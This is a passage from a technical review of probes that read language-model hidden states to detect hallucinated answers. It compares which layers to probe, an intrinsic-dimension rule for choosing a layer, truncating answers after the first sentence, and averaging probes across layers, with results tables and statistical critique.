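| Llama-3-70B | sentence | 80 | 76–80 | 31–35 |
| Llama-2-70B | sentence | 80 | 74–78 | 76–80 |
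| Llama-2-70B | short | 80 | 76–80 | 75–79 |
| Llama-2-7B | short | 32 | 28–32 | 18–22 |
| Mistral-7B | short | 32 | 28–32 | 12–16 |
| Phi-3 Mini | short | 32 | 21–25 | 25–29 |

For full sentences, the best layers for predicting entropy were still close to the end in both 70-billion-parameter models. In Llama-3-70B, changing only what the probe had to predict moved the best layers from the end of the network to about 40% depth. With only 1,000 to 2,000 examples per setting, chance may have affected which layers scored best in some cases. But the pattern makes it unlikely that the last layers generally discard information about uncertainty. It also gives builders a reason not to copy the best layer from a study that trained its probes on a different kind of label.

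### Seven models with seven best depths

The widest spread of best layers comes from Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*. They asked seven models the same 500 TriviaQA questions and marked an answer as correct if it matched the reference after minor clean-up. For each layer, they compressed the hidden states to between 97 and 184 numbers and trained a logistic regression probe. They read the last prompt token and the first four positions of the answer. (The title refers to a second experiment, in which they pushed the hidden states along the probe's direction and corrected none of the wrong answers.)

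The depths below are for the last prompt token, and the p-values test the difference between that position and the fourth token of the answer:

| Model | Parameters | Best depth | AUC before answer | AUC four tokens in | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 9% | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.864 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 45% | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.596 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 0% | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.680 |
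| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 47% | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 59% | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.054 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 25% | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.989 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 85% | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.038 |

Most of these depths deserve little trust. With 500 questions, about 320 of which Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly, the standard error of an AUC near 0.63 is about 0.025, so a probe with a true AUC of 0.63 could easily come out at 0.58 or 0.68. GPT-2 Small answered only 66 questions correctly, which raises the standard error to about 0.04. A sweep then picks the highest of 12 or more such values. Every layer is tested on the same questions, so the errors are partly correlated and differences between layers are less noisy than the AUCs themselves. But Roy and colleagues report significance tests only for token positions, not for layers, and the reported results do not show that any of the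 seven peaks is real. Pythia-160M's AUC before the answer is below chance, so its best depth is not meaningful.

The result for Pythia-410M is probably an artefact, as Roy and colleagues suspect. Its best layer is the embedding layer, which comes before any attention. In Pythia models, the embedding vector depends only on the token itself, because position information enters later, through attention. If every prompt ended in the same token, the vector would be the same for every question and the AUC would be exactly 0.5. A higher AUC means that either the last token varied with the question or the extraction went wrong.

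The comparison of positions is also weak. The drop that Roy and colleagues report for Pythia-1.4B does not survive the Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, although they say it does. With seven tests, the correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and none of the seven is that low. Even a real drop over the first four tokens would not show that probes work better on the prompt than on the answer, because Orgad and colleagues' AUCs also dipped before their peak.

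In the five models with 410 million parameters or more, the average probability of the answer's tokens outperformed the probe by 0.02 to 0.10, even when the probe used its best position. But that average can be computed only after the model has written something, so the main argument for using weak probes like these on the prompt is that they give an earlier warning.

### How much the choice of layer costs

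Three of these studies tested Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA before the answer, which gives a rough check on how stable the best layer is:

| Study | Probe | Training questions | AUC | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | logistic regression | 400 | 0.630 | 85% |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | difference of averages | about 48,500 | 0.758 | 79% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | small transformer | about 20,000 | 0.873 | 71% (on WebQuestions) |

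The AUCs differ by 0.24, but the best depths all lie between 71% and 85%. Training set size probably explains only part of the difference in AUC, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues matched their full result with 2,560 questions and did reasonably well with 160. The labels may also have contributed, because exact matching, as in Roy and colleagues' study, marks a right answer as wrong if the model phrases it differently.

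Other Qwen models peak at similar depths. For reading before the answer, Mrykhin and Malykh found that the median best layer over three datasets was at 68% depth in Qwen3-0.6B, 69% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Qwen3-32B. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found 69% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. Llama and Mistral models of similar size to Qwen2.5-7B peaked earlier, with Llama-3.1-8B best at 44% depth and Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B at 50%. In DRIFT's sweep, LLaMA-2-7B also peaked at 44%. On this evidence, the middle layers suit Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters but are too early for Qwen. These are few models, though, and Gemma-3-4B fits neither group neatly. Different versions of the DRIFT paper put its peak at layers 18 to 20 of 26 or at layer 28 of 35, on a curve that fluctuates from layer to layer.

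Moving from the last prompt token to the second-last hardly changes the best layer. Mrykhin and Malykh's median stayed the same for the two smaller Qwen3 models and moved from 83% to 89% for the largest. The best layer varied more with the kind of question. Before the answer was written, the median was 58% on TriviaQA, 69% on GSM8K and 83% on MedQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. Each of these medians comes from only three models.

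Choosing the wrong layer does much harm only if probe performance falls steeply around the best layer. The clearest measurements come from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who chose each model's best layer on TriviaQA, then checked how much better another layer would have done on their other datasets. On the questions about cities and Olympic medals, the TriviaQA layer scored 0.02 below the best layer on average and never more than about 0.05 below, although the best layer was sometimes far away. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the best layer was 14 on TriviaQA but 30 on the city questions, where using layer 30 would have gained 0.051. These gaps are probably somewhat too high, because each dataset's best layer was partly best by chance. On simple arithmetic, the average gap was larger, at 0.08.

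Reading from too early a layer does more damage. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that early layers generally did poorly and the AUC levelled off around the midpoint. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that probes on answers had an AUC of 0.741 at 20% depth and 0.898 at 85%. For a builder who is unsure, a layer somewhat past the middle is therefore a better choice than one before it. Bhatnagar and colleagues had good results using layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, at 68% depth, for every combination of training and test data. Most of their question-only AUCs on unfamiliar datasets stayed between 0.72 and 0.88.

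The best layer in Llama-3.3-70B varies widely between datasets, sometimes with little difference in score. On TriviaQA, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the best layer was 76 of 80, or 95% depth, which is about where Obeso and colleagues read the same model in long answers. On the medal questions, the best layer was 40, but it scored only slightly higher than layer 76 (0.794 against 0.772). On arithmetic, the best layer was 32, and its lead over layer 76 was larger (0.979 against 0.835).

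## Choosing a layer without testing them all

The best layer varies between models, so a builder often cannot copy it from another study. Many earlier studies read the middle layer or tried a few candidates. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) tested layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 of two 32-layer models, and later work often used a similar grid. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues) looked for a property of the hidden states that would identify the best layer without training a probe on every layer.

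### Fixed layers and small grids

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, so hydrogen might get the atomic number 34. They ran each statement through the model and used a small neural network to classify it as true or false from the hidden state at its final token. They trained this network on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

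They also had one of the models, OPT-6.7B, write statements of its own. Three people fact-checked the 245 usable ones, and the networks trained on the supplied statements then had to judge them. The first two columns of results below give accuracy, and the third gives AUC:

| Layer | OPT-6.7B, supplied statements | Llama-2-7B, supplied statements | OPT-6.7B, its own statements (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
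| 16 | 0.652 | 0.830 | 0.661 |
| 20 | 0.710 | 0.806 | 0.718 |
| 24 | 0.689 | 0.762 | 0.744 |
| 28 | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.761 |
| 32 (last) | 0.645 | 0.711 | 0.759 |

On the supplied statements, the last layer is 0.065 below the best layer for OPT and 0.119 below it for Llama 2. These results are an early source of the claim that middle layers beat the final one. On the model's own statements, however, the middle layer is the worst of the five and the last layer nearly matches the best. Azaria and Mitchell call this perplexing and offer no explanation. With 245 statements, the standard error of each AUC is about 0.03, so the order of the last three layers means little, but the gap of 0.10 between layers 16 and 28 is unlikely to be chance. The third column is more relevant to hallucination probes because they judge text the model wrote.

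A small grid can also miss the best layer. In the table, the best layer for Llama 2 is the earliest one tested, so the real peak could be before layer 16. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) still used the grid. It tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth from last and the last, and reported the best.

A probe on a fixed middle layer may perform nearly as well as one on the best layer. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained linear probes on three models and three datasets that pair factual answers with hallucinated ones. The best layer was 14 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 of 32 for Mistral-7B and 18 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B. The average AUC was 0.952 with the best layer in each case and 0.941 with the middle layer throughout. However, the probes were applied to answers supplied with the datasets, a setting in which Azaria and Mitchell's middle layers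 also did well.

Testing only some layers loses little performance, partly because neighbouring layers often give similar results. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that probe performance levelled off across a broad range of upper-middle layers in two Qwen3 models. It peaked at layer 23 of 36 in both. In the smaller model, the AUC at that layer was 0.726, with a confidence interval of 0.708 to 0.745 that overlapped the intervals of most neighbouring layers. These probes were used to detect errors in reasoning rather than made-up facts.

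### Four explanations for the middle layers

Wang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct and four models from the Llama 3 family, all open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions from five datasets, as briefly as possible and in at most 30 tokens. Questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA came alone, while those from CoQA, SQuAD and PsiLoQA came with a passage to answer from. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct also summarised documents from HaluEval and CNN/Daily Mail.

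One study trained a small neural network for each layer on the hidden state at the last generated token. Each question dataset supplied 9,000 answers for training, 1,000 for validation and between 7,405 and 10,000 for testing. The best layer was always an intermediate one, but which one depended on the model and the dataset.

Choosing the best layer by its test score can make an intermediate layer look better than it is. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that, in models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer that had seemed better than the output was actually worse by more than 0.01. The bias should be much smaller in Wang and colleagues' question-answering tests, where thousands of test answers keep the standard error of an AUC near 0.005.

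Wang and colleagues considered four hypotheses about why intermediate layers do well. Each one implies something to measure at every layer and a rule for choosing among the results:

| Hypothesis: intermediate layers… | Measure | Layer to choose |
|---|---|---|
| hold rich and varied meaning | RankMe | highest value |
| hold features that suit the task | validation loss | lowest value |
| | relative gradient norm | highest value |
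| | signal-to-noise ratio | highest value |
| compress redundant information | curvature | lowest value |
| have a high capacity for information | intrinsic dimension | highest value |

RankMe estimates how many directions the hidden states spread over. It stacks the states of all the answers into a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values, which measure the spread along a set of perpendicular directions. It then divides them by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on:

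RankMe = exp(−Σ p log p)

Two equal singular values give 2, while values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75 because the second direction contributes less. The idea is that a linear boundary can separate two classes more easily when the points spread over more directions.

The three measures for the second hypothesis all come from the probe. Validation loss is the probe's average loss on held-out answers. The gradient is the direction in which changing the probe's weights would alter this loss fastest, and the relative gradient norm is the gradient's length divided by the length of the weight vector. The signal-to-noise ratio is meant to measure how much different answers would move the weights in the same direction. A probe is supposed to learn quickly from a layer with large gradients. But a large gradient after training can also mean that the probe fits badly, which may be why this rule did poorly.

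The hidden states of successive tokens at one layer can be treated as points on a path. Curvature is the average angle at which this path turns, so a straight path has zero curvature. Earlier work found that language models straighten these paths most in the intermediate layers.

The hypotheses are not strictly mutually exclusive, though the first and third seem to conflict, since one favours states that spread widely and the other favours compression. They also leave out the explanation that Bhatnagar and colleagues gave for the decline in late layers, that the model discards a confidence signal it no longer needs. If one of the rules succeeded, that would show that its measure tracks probe performance but would not prove the hypothesis behind it.

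### How to estimate intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate each point. Points along a bent wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the wire occupies three-dimensional space, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate each one. Similarly, hidden states of 4,096 numbers can lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions.

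Wang and colleagues estimated it with TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours". For each answer, the method takes the hidden state at one layer and finds the distances r₁ and r₂ to the nearest and second-nearest states from other answers. It then computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, which is always at least 1.

The distribution of this ratio depends on the dimension d. Suppose that the states around a given point are spread evenly over d dimensions. The volume of a ball of radius r is then proportional to r^d. If the second neighbour is at distance r₂, the first is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of that radius. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is the smaller ball's share of the volume, (1/μ)^d. This is also the chance that the ratio exceeds μ, so the share of ratios at or below μ is

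F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

Half the ratios lie below the median, so setting F to 1/2 gives

d = ln 2 / ln(median ratio)

A median ratio of 1.07 gives a dimension of 0.693/0.0677, or about 10. A median of 2 would mean one dimension, and 1.41 would mean two. The ratio shrinks as the dimension grows because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so the first and second neighbours are almost equally far away.

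TwoNN uses all the answers, not just the median. Rearranging the formula gives −ln(1 − F) = d ln μ, so plotting −ln(1 − F) against ln μ should produce a straight line through the origin, and its slope is the estimate of d.

When the ratio is close to 1, small errors in it change the estimated dimension a lot. A median of 1.02 gives a dimension of 35, and a median of 1.01 gives 70. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which also measures the intrinsic dimension of each layer of a language model, uses the values only to rank layers. Finding the peak also requires only the ranking, so an error that inflated the estimates equally at every layer would not change the result.

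But an error that varied between layers could create or move a peak. For example, *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) found a peak at 22% to 24% depth in two image networks and noted that ratios close to 1 could be inflating the estimates at that depth.

### The first effective peak

Choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension did not work well. Wang and colleagues noticed that intrinsic dimension usually peaks in the middle of the network and often peaks again near the end, and that the second peak tends to be higher. They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and that the second comes from information about particular words, which returns as the model prepares to predict the next token.

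Their rule, called FEPoID (for "first effective peak of intrinsic dimension"), therefore looks for the first peak that isn't merely a bump on a rising curve. It goes through the peaks from the lowest layer upwards, with a fixed look-ahead of w layers. A peak at layer ℓ fails if both of these hold:

- The dimension at layer ℓ + w is higher than at the peak.
- The dimension rises at every step from layer ℓ + 1 to layer ℓ + w.

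The rule chooses the first peak that passes, or the lowest peak if none pass. The look-ahead does not extend past the last layer.

Take a ten-layer model with these dimensions and a look-ahead of 3:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

The first peak is at layer 2, with a value of 8. The next three values are 7, 9 and 11, which rise at every step and end above 8, so this peak fails. The next peak is at layer 6, with a value of 12. The three values after it are 10, 9 and 13, which end above 12 but fall from 10 to 9, so this peak passes and the rule picks layer 6. Choosing the layer with the highest dimension would have picked layer 10.

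A longer look-ahead often lets more early peaks through, because a peak then fails only if the dimension rises without interruption over more layers. With a look-ahead of 7 in this example, the rule would accept the peak at layer 2. Wang and colleagues used 3 for the smallest model and 7 for the others. Their results changed little with other settings, probably because the measured curves are smoother than the one in this example.

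*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* supports nearly the opposite rule, which is to choose a layer near a relative minimum of the intrinsic dimension. In the protein and image models it covers, the dimension rises, then falls to a low region where the states best express meaning. On the curve above, this rule would suggest layer 8, two layers past the peak. Wang and colleagues did not include such a rule in their comparison, so it is unclear whether the peak itself matters or any layer around the middle would do.

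### What the rule gains

The table gives average AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, all from probes that read the last generated token. The last column is the average time taken to compute each measure for all 32 layers of the Llama model on one question dataset:

| Rule | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
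| RankMe | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 | 27 |
| Curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 | 45 |
| Validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 | 30 |
| Relative gradient norm | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.577 | 0.730 | 58 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 | 58 |
| Highest dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 | 10 |
| First effective peak | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 | 10 |

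The first effective peak has the highest average in all four columns, but on questions its lead over validation loss is tiny. The averages are 0.7253 against 0.7250 for Llama and 0.8531 against 0.8457 for Mistral. On Llama, the peak rule scores 0.021 higher on SQuAD and 0.013 higher on HotpotQA, but 0.035 lower on TriviaQA (0.7516 against 0.7861). Over all five models, with and without the truncation method described below, the peak rule has the higher average in nine of ten comparisons, but its lead averages only 0.002.

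The peak rule's lead is larger on summaries. For Llama, it is 0.017, but all the rules give AUCs around 0.6, which is too low for a useful detector. For Mistral, the peak rule beats validation loss by 0.060 and the next-best rule, curvature, by 0.030. This is the best evidence for the peak rule, but it comes from one model and two datasets.

The comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, choosing the layer with the highest AUC on the validation data. The layer with the lowest loss may not have the highest AUC, because a few very confident mistakes raise the loss a lot but affect the AUC much less. Many builders already select by AUC. *LUMOS* (2026) does so on a held-out development set, and Bajwa and Poesio do so with cross-validation on their training data. Selecting by AUC might have closed the gap on Mistral's summaries.

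Skipping the full sweep also saves little time. Wang and colleagues measured about 30 seconds to train and check a probe on all 32 layers, only 20 seconds longer than the peak rule, although they call evaluating every candidate layer impractical. Lee and colleagues also report about 30 seconds to score every layer with five-fold cross-validation on 5,000 examples. Bajwa and Poesio reduced the computation further by using the difference between the two classes' average states as the probe's weights, which takes one formula instead of repeated training steps. Both approaches need the hidden states from every layer, which a single pass through the model supplies.

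The peak rule's advantage is that it needs no labels. A builder with 100 labelled answers and 10,000 unlabelled ones could use all of them to estimate the intrinsic dimension, whereas a sweep would have to compare layers using very noisy AUCs from the 100 labelled answers. The builder would still need those labelled answers to train the probe. Wang and colleagues had 10,000 labelled answers for training and validation on each question dataset, so their results don't show how the two methods compare when labels are scarce.

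### Distance from the last layer and from the best one

Wang and colleagues compare their peak rule with the last layer and the best layer only in charts. On average, the peak rule beats the last layer for every model, and it comes closer to the best layer than two earlier detectors that have their own layer rules.

In the same paper's results on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PsiLoQA, intrinsic dimension is often highest very late in the network. For the Llama and Mistral Instruct models, choosing the layer with the highest dimension on these datasets gives AUCs 0.04 to 0.10 lower than the peak rule does. A probe at the last layer may well lose about as much.

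The best layer is at least as good as any layer chosen by another rule. For Llama on TriviaQA, choosing by validation loss gave a layer that was 0.035 better than the peak rule's, so the peak rule's layer was worse than the best one by at least that much. On the other four datasets for Llama, and on four of the five for Mistral, no other rule chose a better layer than the peak rule did.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the layer their rule chooses holds more abstract meaning than its neighbours. They trained linear probes on that layer and on the three layers either side of it in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes predicted whether answers were correct, sorted news articles by topic, classified descriptions of people and things, or detected sentences in which a random word had replaced the original.

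The chosen layer was best or close to best on most of these tasks, but the differences between layers were often negligible. For news topics, all seven layers scored between 0.983 and 0.984. On TriviaQA, they scored between 0.847 and 0.856, and the next layer up did slightly better than the chosen one. These results are weak evidence that the first peak marks a special layer for meaning.

On PsiLoQA, the AUC fell from 0.885 at the chosen layer to 0.792 at the next one, then returned to 0.856 at the one after. This looks more like instability in training the probe than the effect of a single layer's update, though such an update could cause it in principle. If retraining a probe can shift its AUC by several hundredths, the average lead of 0.002 over validation loss is very weak evidence about which rule is better.

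Outside language models, the last layer can be a good choice. In an image model trained to recognise objects, accuracy on another set of pictures rose with every layer up to the last. The intrinsic dimension peaked one layer earlier, where the rule stopped. The rise in accuracy fits the view that the late layers of language models do worse because they have to prepare the next token, but image and language models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether that view is right.

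### Cutting the answer after its first sentence

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, moving the probe to an earlier token raised the average AUC more than any change of layer rule did. The probes in the table of layer rules read the last generated token, and by then a model may have moved on from its answer. Wang and colleagues show three ways in which this Llama model did so:

- **Contradiction.** Asked whether two film directors shared a nationality, the model began with "No" and ended by saying that the answer was yes.
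- **Drift.** After giving Anne Rice's date of birth, it went on to describe Rice's novels.
- **Repetition.** Asked where a radio station was, it gave the same location again and again until it ran out of tokens.

In each case, the last state reflects text that has little to do with the answer or even conflicts with it. Probing the exact answer tokens would avoid this problem but requires finding them first. First-sentence truncation is simpler. A short program finds the first full stop that ends a sentence, ignoring those in decimals, initials and abbreviations such as "Dr." and "U.S." The probe reads the last token of that sentence. Short replies usually give the answer in the first sentence, so this token tends to come soon after the answer.

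These are the average AUCs over the five question datasets, with the peak rule choosing the layer each time:

| Model | Last generated token | End of first sentence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.150 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.069 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.754 | 0.834 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.080 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.853 | 0.869 | 0.016 |

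Moving the probe from the last token to the end of the first sentence helps Mistral little, because Mistral usually stops shortly after its first sentence and the two positions are often close or identical. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often keeps writing until it reaches the 30-token limit. At the last token, Mistral's probes score 0.853 and Llama's score 0.725, but at the end of the first sentence Llama's are slightly ahead. Most of the apparent difference between the models therefore came from where each one stopped writing.

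With truncation, even the worst of the seven layer rules has an average AUC of 0.729 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, slightly above the best rule without truncation. The gain from truncation ranges from 0.048 on HotpotQA to 0.252 on SQuAD. A builder who has been reading the last token of replies that run on should probably fix that before comparing layers.

Truncation also helped methods that don't use hidden states. Predictive entropy, which measures uncertainty from the probabilities of several sampled answers, improved from 0.582 to 0.764 for the same model. This suggests that the extra text hurt detection in general, not just the probe. Some of the gain could also come from cleaner labels if the language model that judged the answers saw only the shortened versions, because a reply that contains "No" and later "yes" is harder to mark as right or wrong than its first sentence alone.

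The intrinsic dimension at the chosen layers hardly changed with truncation, even though the AUC rose sharply. The dimension may help locate a good layer, but it evidently doesn't measure how much a probe can learn there. The separation between correct and wrong answers did increase. On TriviaQA, the variance between the two classes rose from 0.13% to 1.85% of the variance within them. The classes still overlap heavily in most directions, but a trained probe can use the few in which they differ.

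The method suits these tests because the models were told to answer briefly. It would work less well for a model that restates the question or reasons before answering, since the first sentence might end before the answer appears. In a biography, the first full stop may come after a name and a date of birth, and the state there cannot reflect an invented prize in the fifth sentence. Even a two-sentence summary can have its only error in the second sentence, and Wang and colleagues ran their summary tests without truncation.

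## Combining several layers

A detector that reads every layer doesn't need a rule for choosing one. The simplest version trains one probe per layer and averages their scores. More complex versions learn how much weight to give each layer, or take the whole grid of layers and tokens as input. All of them need more storage than a one-layer probe. One compromise is to read two layers, as a probe from the interpretability company Goodfire does.

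Probes that read many layers usually outperform the single-layer probe in the same study. How strongly this supports combining layers depends on whether the single-layer probe reads the best layer, a badly chosen one or simply the last.

### One probe per layer, averaged

In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested averaging across layers on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The attention part of each layer has several heads, each of which produces a short vector (128 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B). Their detector uses these vectors at the last prompt token instead of the token's full hidden state. Guo and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on every head and kept the head with the highest training AUC in each layer. The detector's output is the average of the selected probes' raw scores over all layers.

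On TruthfulQA, the model answered each question afterwards, so the detector was predicting mistakes the model had not yet made. The other three datasets, HaluEval2, TrueFalse and HELM, supply statements with labels. There the statement is part of the prompt, so the last prompt token comes after the complete claim. Guo and colleagues compared one layer with all layers only on these three datasets. The table gives AUCs averaged over the six models, and its last column replaces the plain average with weights fitted to the training data:

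| Dataset | Chosen single layer | Average of all layers | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 0.8133 | 0.8313 | 0.8306 |
| TrueFalse | 0.9671 | 0.9750 | 0.9746 |
| HELM | 0.8444 | 0.8845 | 0.8833 |

The plain average beat the chosen layer in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.006 to 0.052. But the chosen layer was a fairly weak baseline. Guo and colleagues chose it by its score on the training data, apparently the same statements used to train its probe, which favours layers whose probes overfit. With Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, they chose a different layer in each of the five rounds of cross-validation. A sweep on separate validation data might have found a better layer.

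A few layers provide most of the benefit. In nine combinations, the AUC rose as the number of evenly spaced layers in the average increased from two to eight, and averaging every layer did at least as well as averaging eight. Averaging over the whole network also beat averaging over either half.

On TruthfulQA, the detector's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.81, the highest of six methods for five of the six models. Its average lead over the next-best method, SIVR-PD, which learns how to combine the layers, was 0.014. That is small given that the detector's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.013 to 0.044 across folds.

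### Why averaging helps

Suppose the scores from K layers each have variance σ² within a class, and every pair of layers has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains K terms of σ² and K(K − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by K² gives

variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

The error in each score can be treated as the sum of an error that all layers share, with variance ρσ², and an error specific to that layer, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging cannot remove the shared error, which might arise, for example, when a statement about an unusual subject raises the score at every layer. The layer-specific errors partly cancel, so averaging K layers divides their contribution to the variance of the average by K.

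If the gap between the average scores of true and false statements is the same at every layer, averaging leaves it unchanged. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is this gap divided by the standard deviation, then rises by a factor of 1/√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). With 32 layers, the factor is 1.76 at ρ = 0.3 but only 1.05 at ρ = 0.9. For scores with a normal distribution,

AUC = Φ(signal-to-noise ratio / √2)

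where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.80 would therefore rise to 0.93 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. Eight layers would already give a factor of 1.61 at ρ = 0.3, which fits the flattening that Guo and colleagues observed.

Real layers are not equally good, and weak ones lower the average gap. Averaging the layers beats using the best one only if the average gap is more than √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K) times the best layer's gap. With 32 layers, this threshold is 57% at ρ = 0.3 and 95% at ρ = 0.9. When the layers mostly agree, a few weak ones can make the average worse than the best layer alone.

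Guo and colleagues' estimates of the shared and separate errors imply correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.65. At a correlation of 0.6, the formula predicts that combining layers gives a signal-to-noise ratio 28% higher than a typical layer's. The measured improvement over the chosen layer was 3% to 27%, which is plausible if the chosen layer was usually better than a typical one.

### Learned weights against a plain average

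Giving better layers more weight should help in principle. If d lists the gap at each layer and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the layers' scores vary together, a set of weights w has

signal-to-noise ratio = (w · d) / √(wᵀΣw)

Fisher's linear discriminant, a method from 1936, gives the weights that maximise this ratio, w = Σ⁻¹d.

If two layers have gaps of 1 and 0.8, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the better layer alone has a gap-to-standard-deviation ratio of 1, and the plain average has a ratio of 1.006. Fisher's method weights the layers unequally, at 72% and 28%, but raises the ratio only to 1.031. If the second gap were 0.6, the plain average's ratio would drop to 0.89, and Fisher's method would give the second layer no weight.

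Guo and colleagues derived how much the best weights can gain over the plain average. Besides their average, the layer scores contain differences between layers, such as whether late layers score higher than early ones. If R is the best possible signal-to-noise ratio divided by the plain average's, then

R² = χ² + (1 − t)² / (1 − θ)

Here χ is the ratio achieved by the differences alone, relative to the ratio achieved by the average. The differences can predict a share θ of the average's variance and a share t of its gap between the classes. The second term measures what remains of the average after removing everything the differences can predict.

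For Llama-3.1-8B on HELM, χ is 0.61, θ is 0.37 and t is 0.33, which gives R = 1.04, a 4% gain. The differences alone would have 61% of the average's signal-to-noise ratio, but they mostly repeat information in the average. If t were 0, R would be 1.40. The 4% gain was measured on the training data, and it shrank to 0.1% on new statements.

Across all 18 combinations, R was between 1.02 and 1.12 on the training data. On new statements, the largest difference in AUC between the two methods was 0.007, in favour of the plain average.

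Learned weights also need more data. With 32 layers, the covariance matrix has 528 distinct entries to estimate. When Guo and colleagues estimated the weights from a sixteenth of the training data, the AUC fell below the plain average's in every combination, by up to 0.092. Pulling the estimated matrix towards one with equal variances and no correlations prevented this loss. But with the full data, this correction gained at most 0.008 over the plain average, even though they chose its strength using the test results. There is little reason to learn linear weights for scores like these.

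### When averaging adds almost nothing

Lee and colleagues found much smaller gains. Their method, LayerMix, scores every layer by cross-validation, keeps the best five and averages their probes' probabilities. In nine combinations of model and dataset, its AUC was 0.0004 to 0.0086 higher than that of the best single layer, with an average of 0.954 compared with 0.952.

Each model's best layer shifted by at most two layers between datasets, and neighbouring layers did almost as well. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the five best layers were 17 to 21, which all scored above 0.93, with the best at 0.943.

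Averaging all layers scored 0.944, better than a random layer (0.918) but worse than the best one. Under the formula above, this improvement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75, higher than in HalluTracer. The weak layers lowered the score most on TruthfulQA, where averaging all layers scored 0.916 and the best layer 0.940. On the dialogue dataset FaithDial, averaging all layers scored slightly higher than the best layer (0.958 against 0.954).

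Three differences probably explain why the two studies disagree about the size of the gain:

- **Input.** Lee and colleagues' probes read the full hidden state, which already includes the updates from all earlier layers. Guo and colleagues' probes each read one attention head, so other layers had more to add.
- **Spread.** LayerMix mostly combines neighbouring layers, whose states differ by only a few updates. HalluTracer averages over the whole network.
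- **Opponent.** Lee and colleagues compared their average with the best layer in hindsight, not one picked on the training data.

Guo and colleagues also tried averaging probes on the full hidden states. This raised the AUC on HELM by 0.018 to 0.023 for five models and hardly changed it on HaluEval2 and TrueFalse. They did not compare that average with a probe on one layer's full hidden state, so it is unclear how much of their gain from averaging would remain with stronger probes.

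Once a builder has tested each layer, averaging the best five takes little extra work but raises the score by only about 0.002. Averaging all the layers is more useful as protection against picking a bad one. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it scored 0.026 higher than the last layer but only 0.003 higher than the middle one.

Both comparisons used text supplied with the datasets, so the results may not hold for text that models write themselves. In a small trial with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues took the difference between the average states of true and false supplied answers and used it to score the model's own answers. The AUC was 0.477, no better than guessing.

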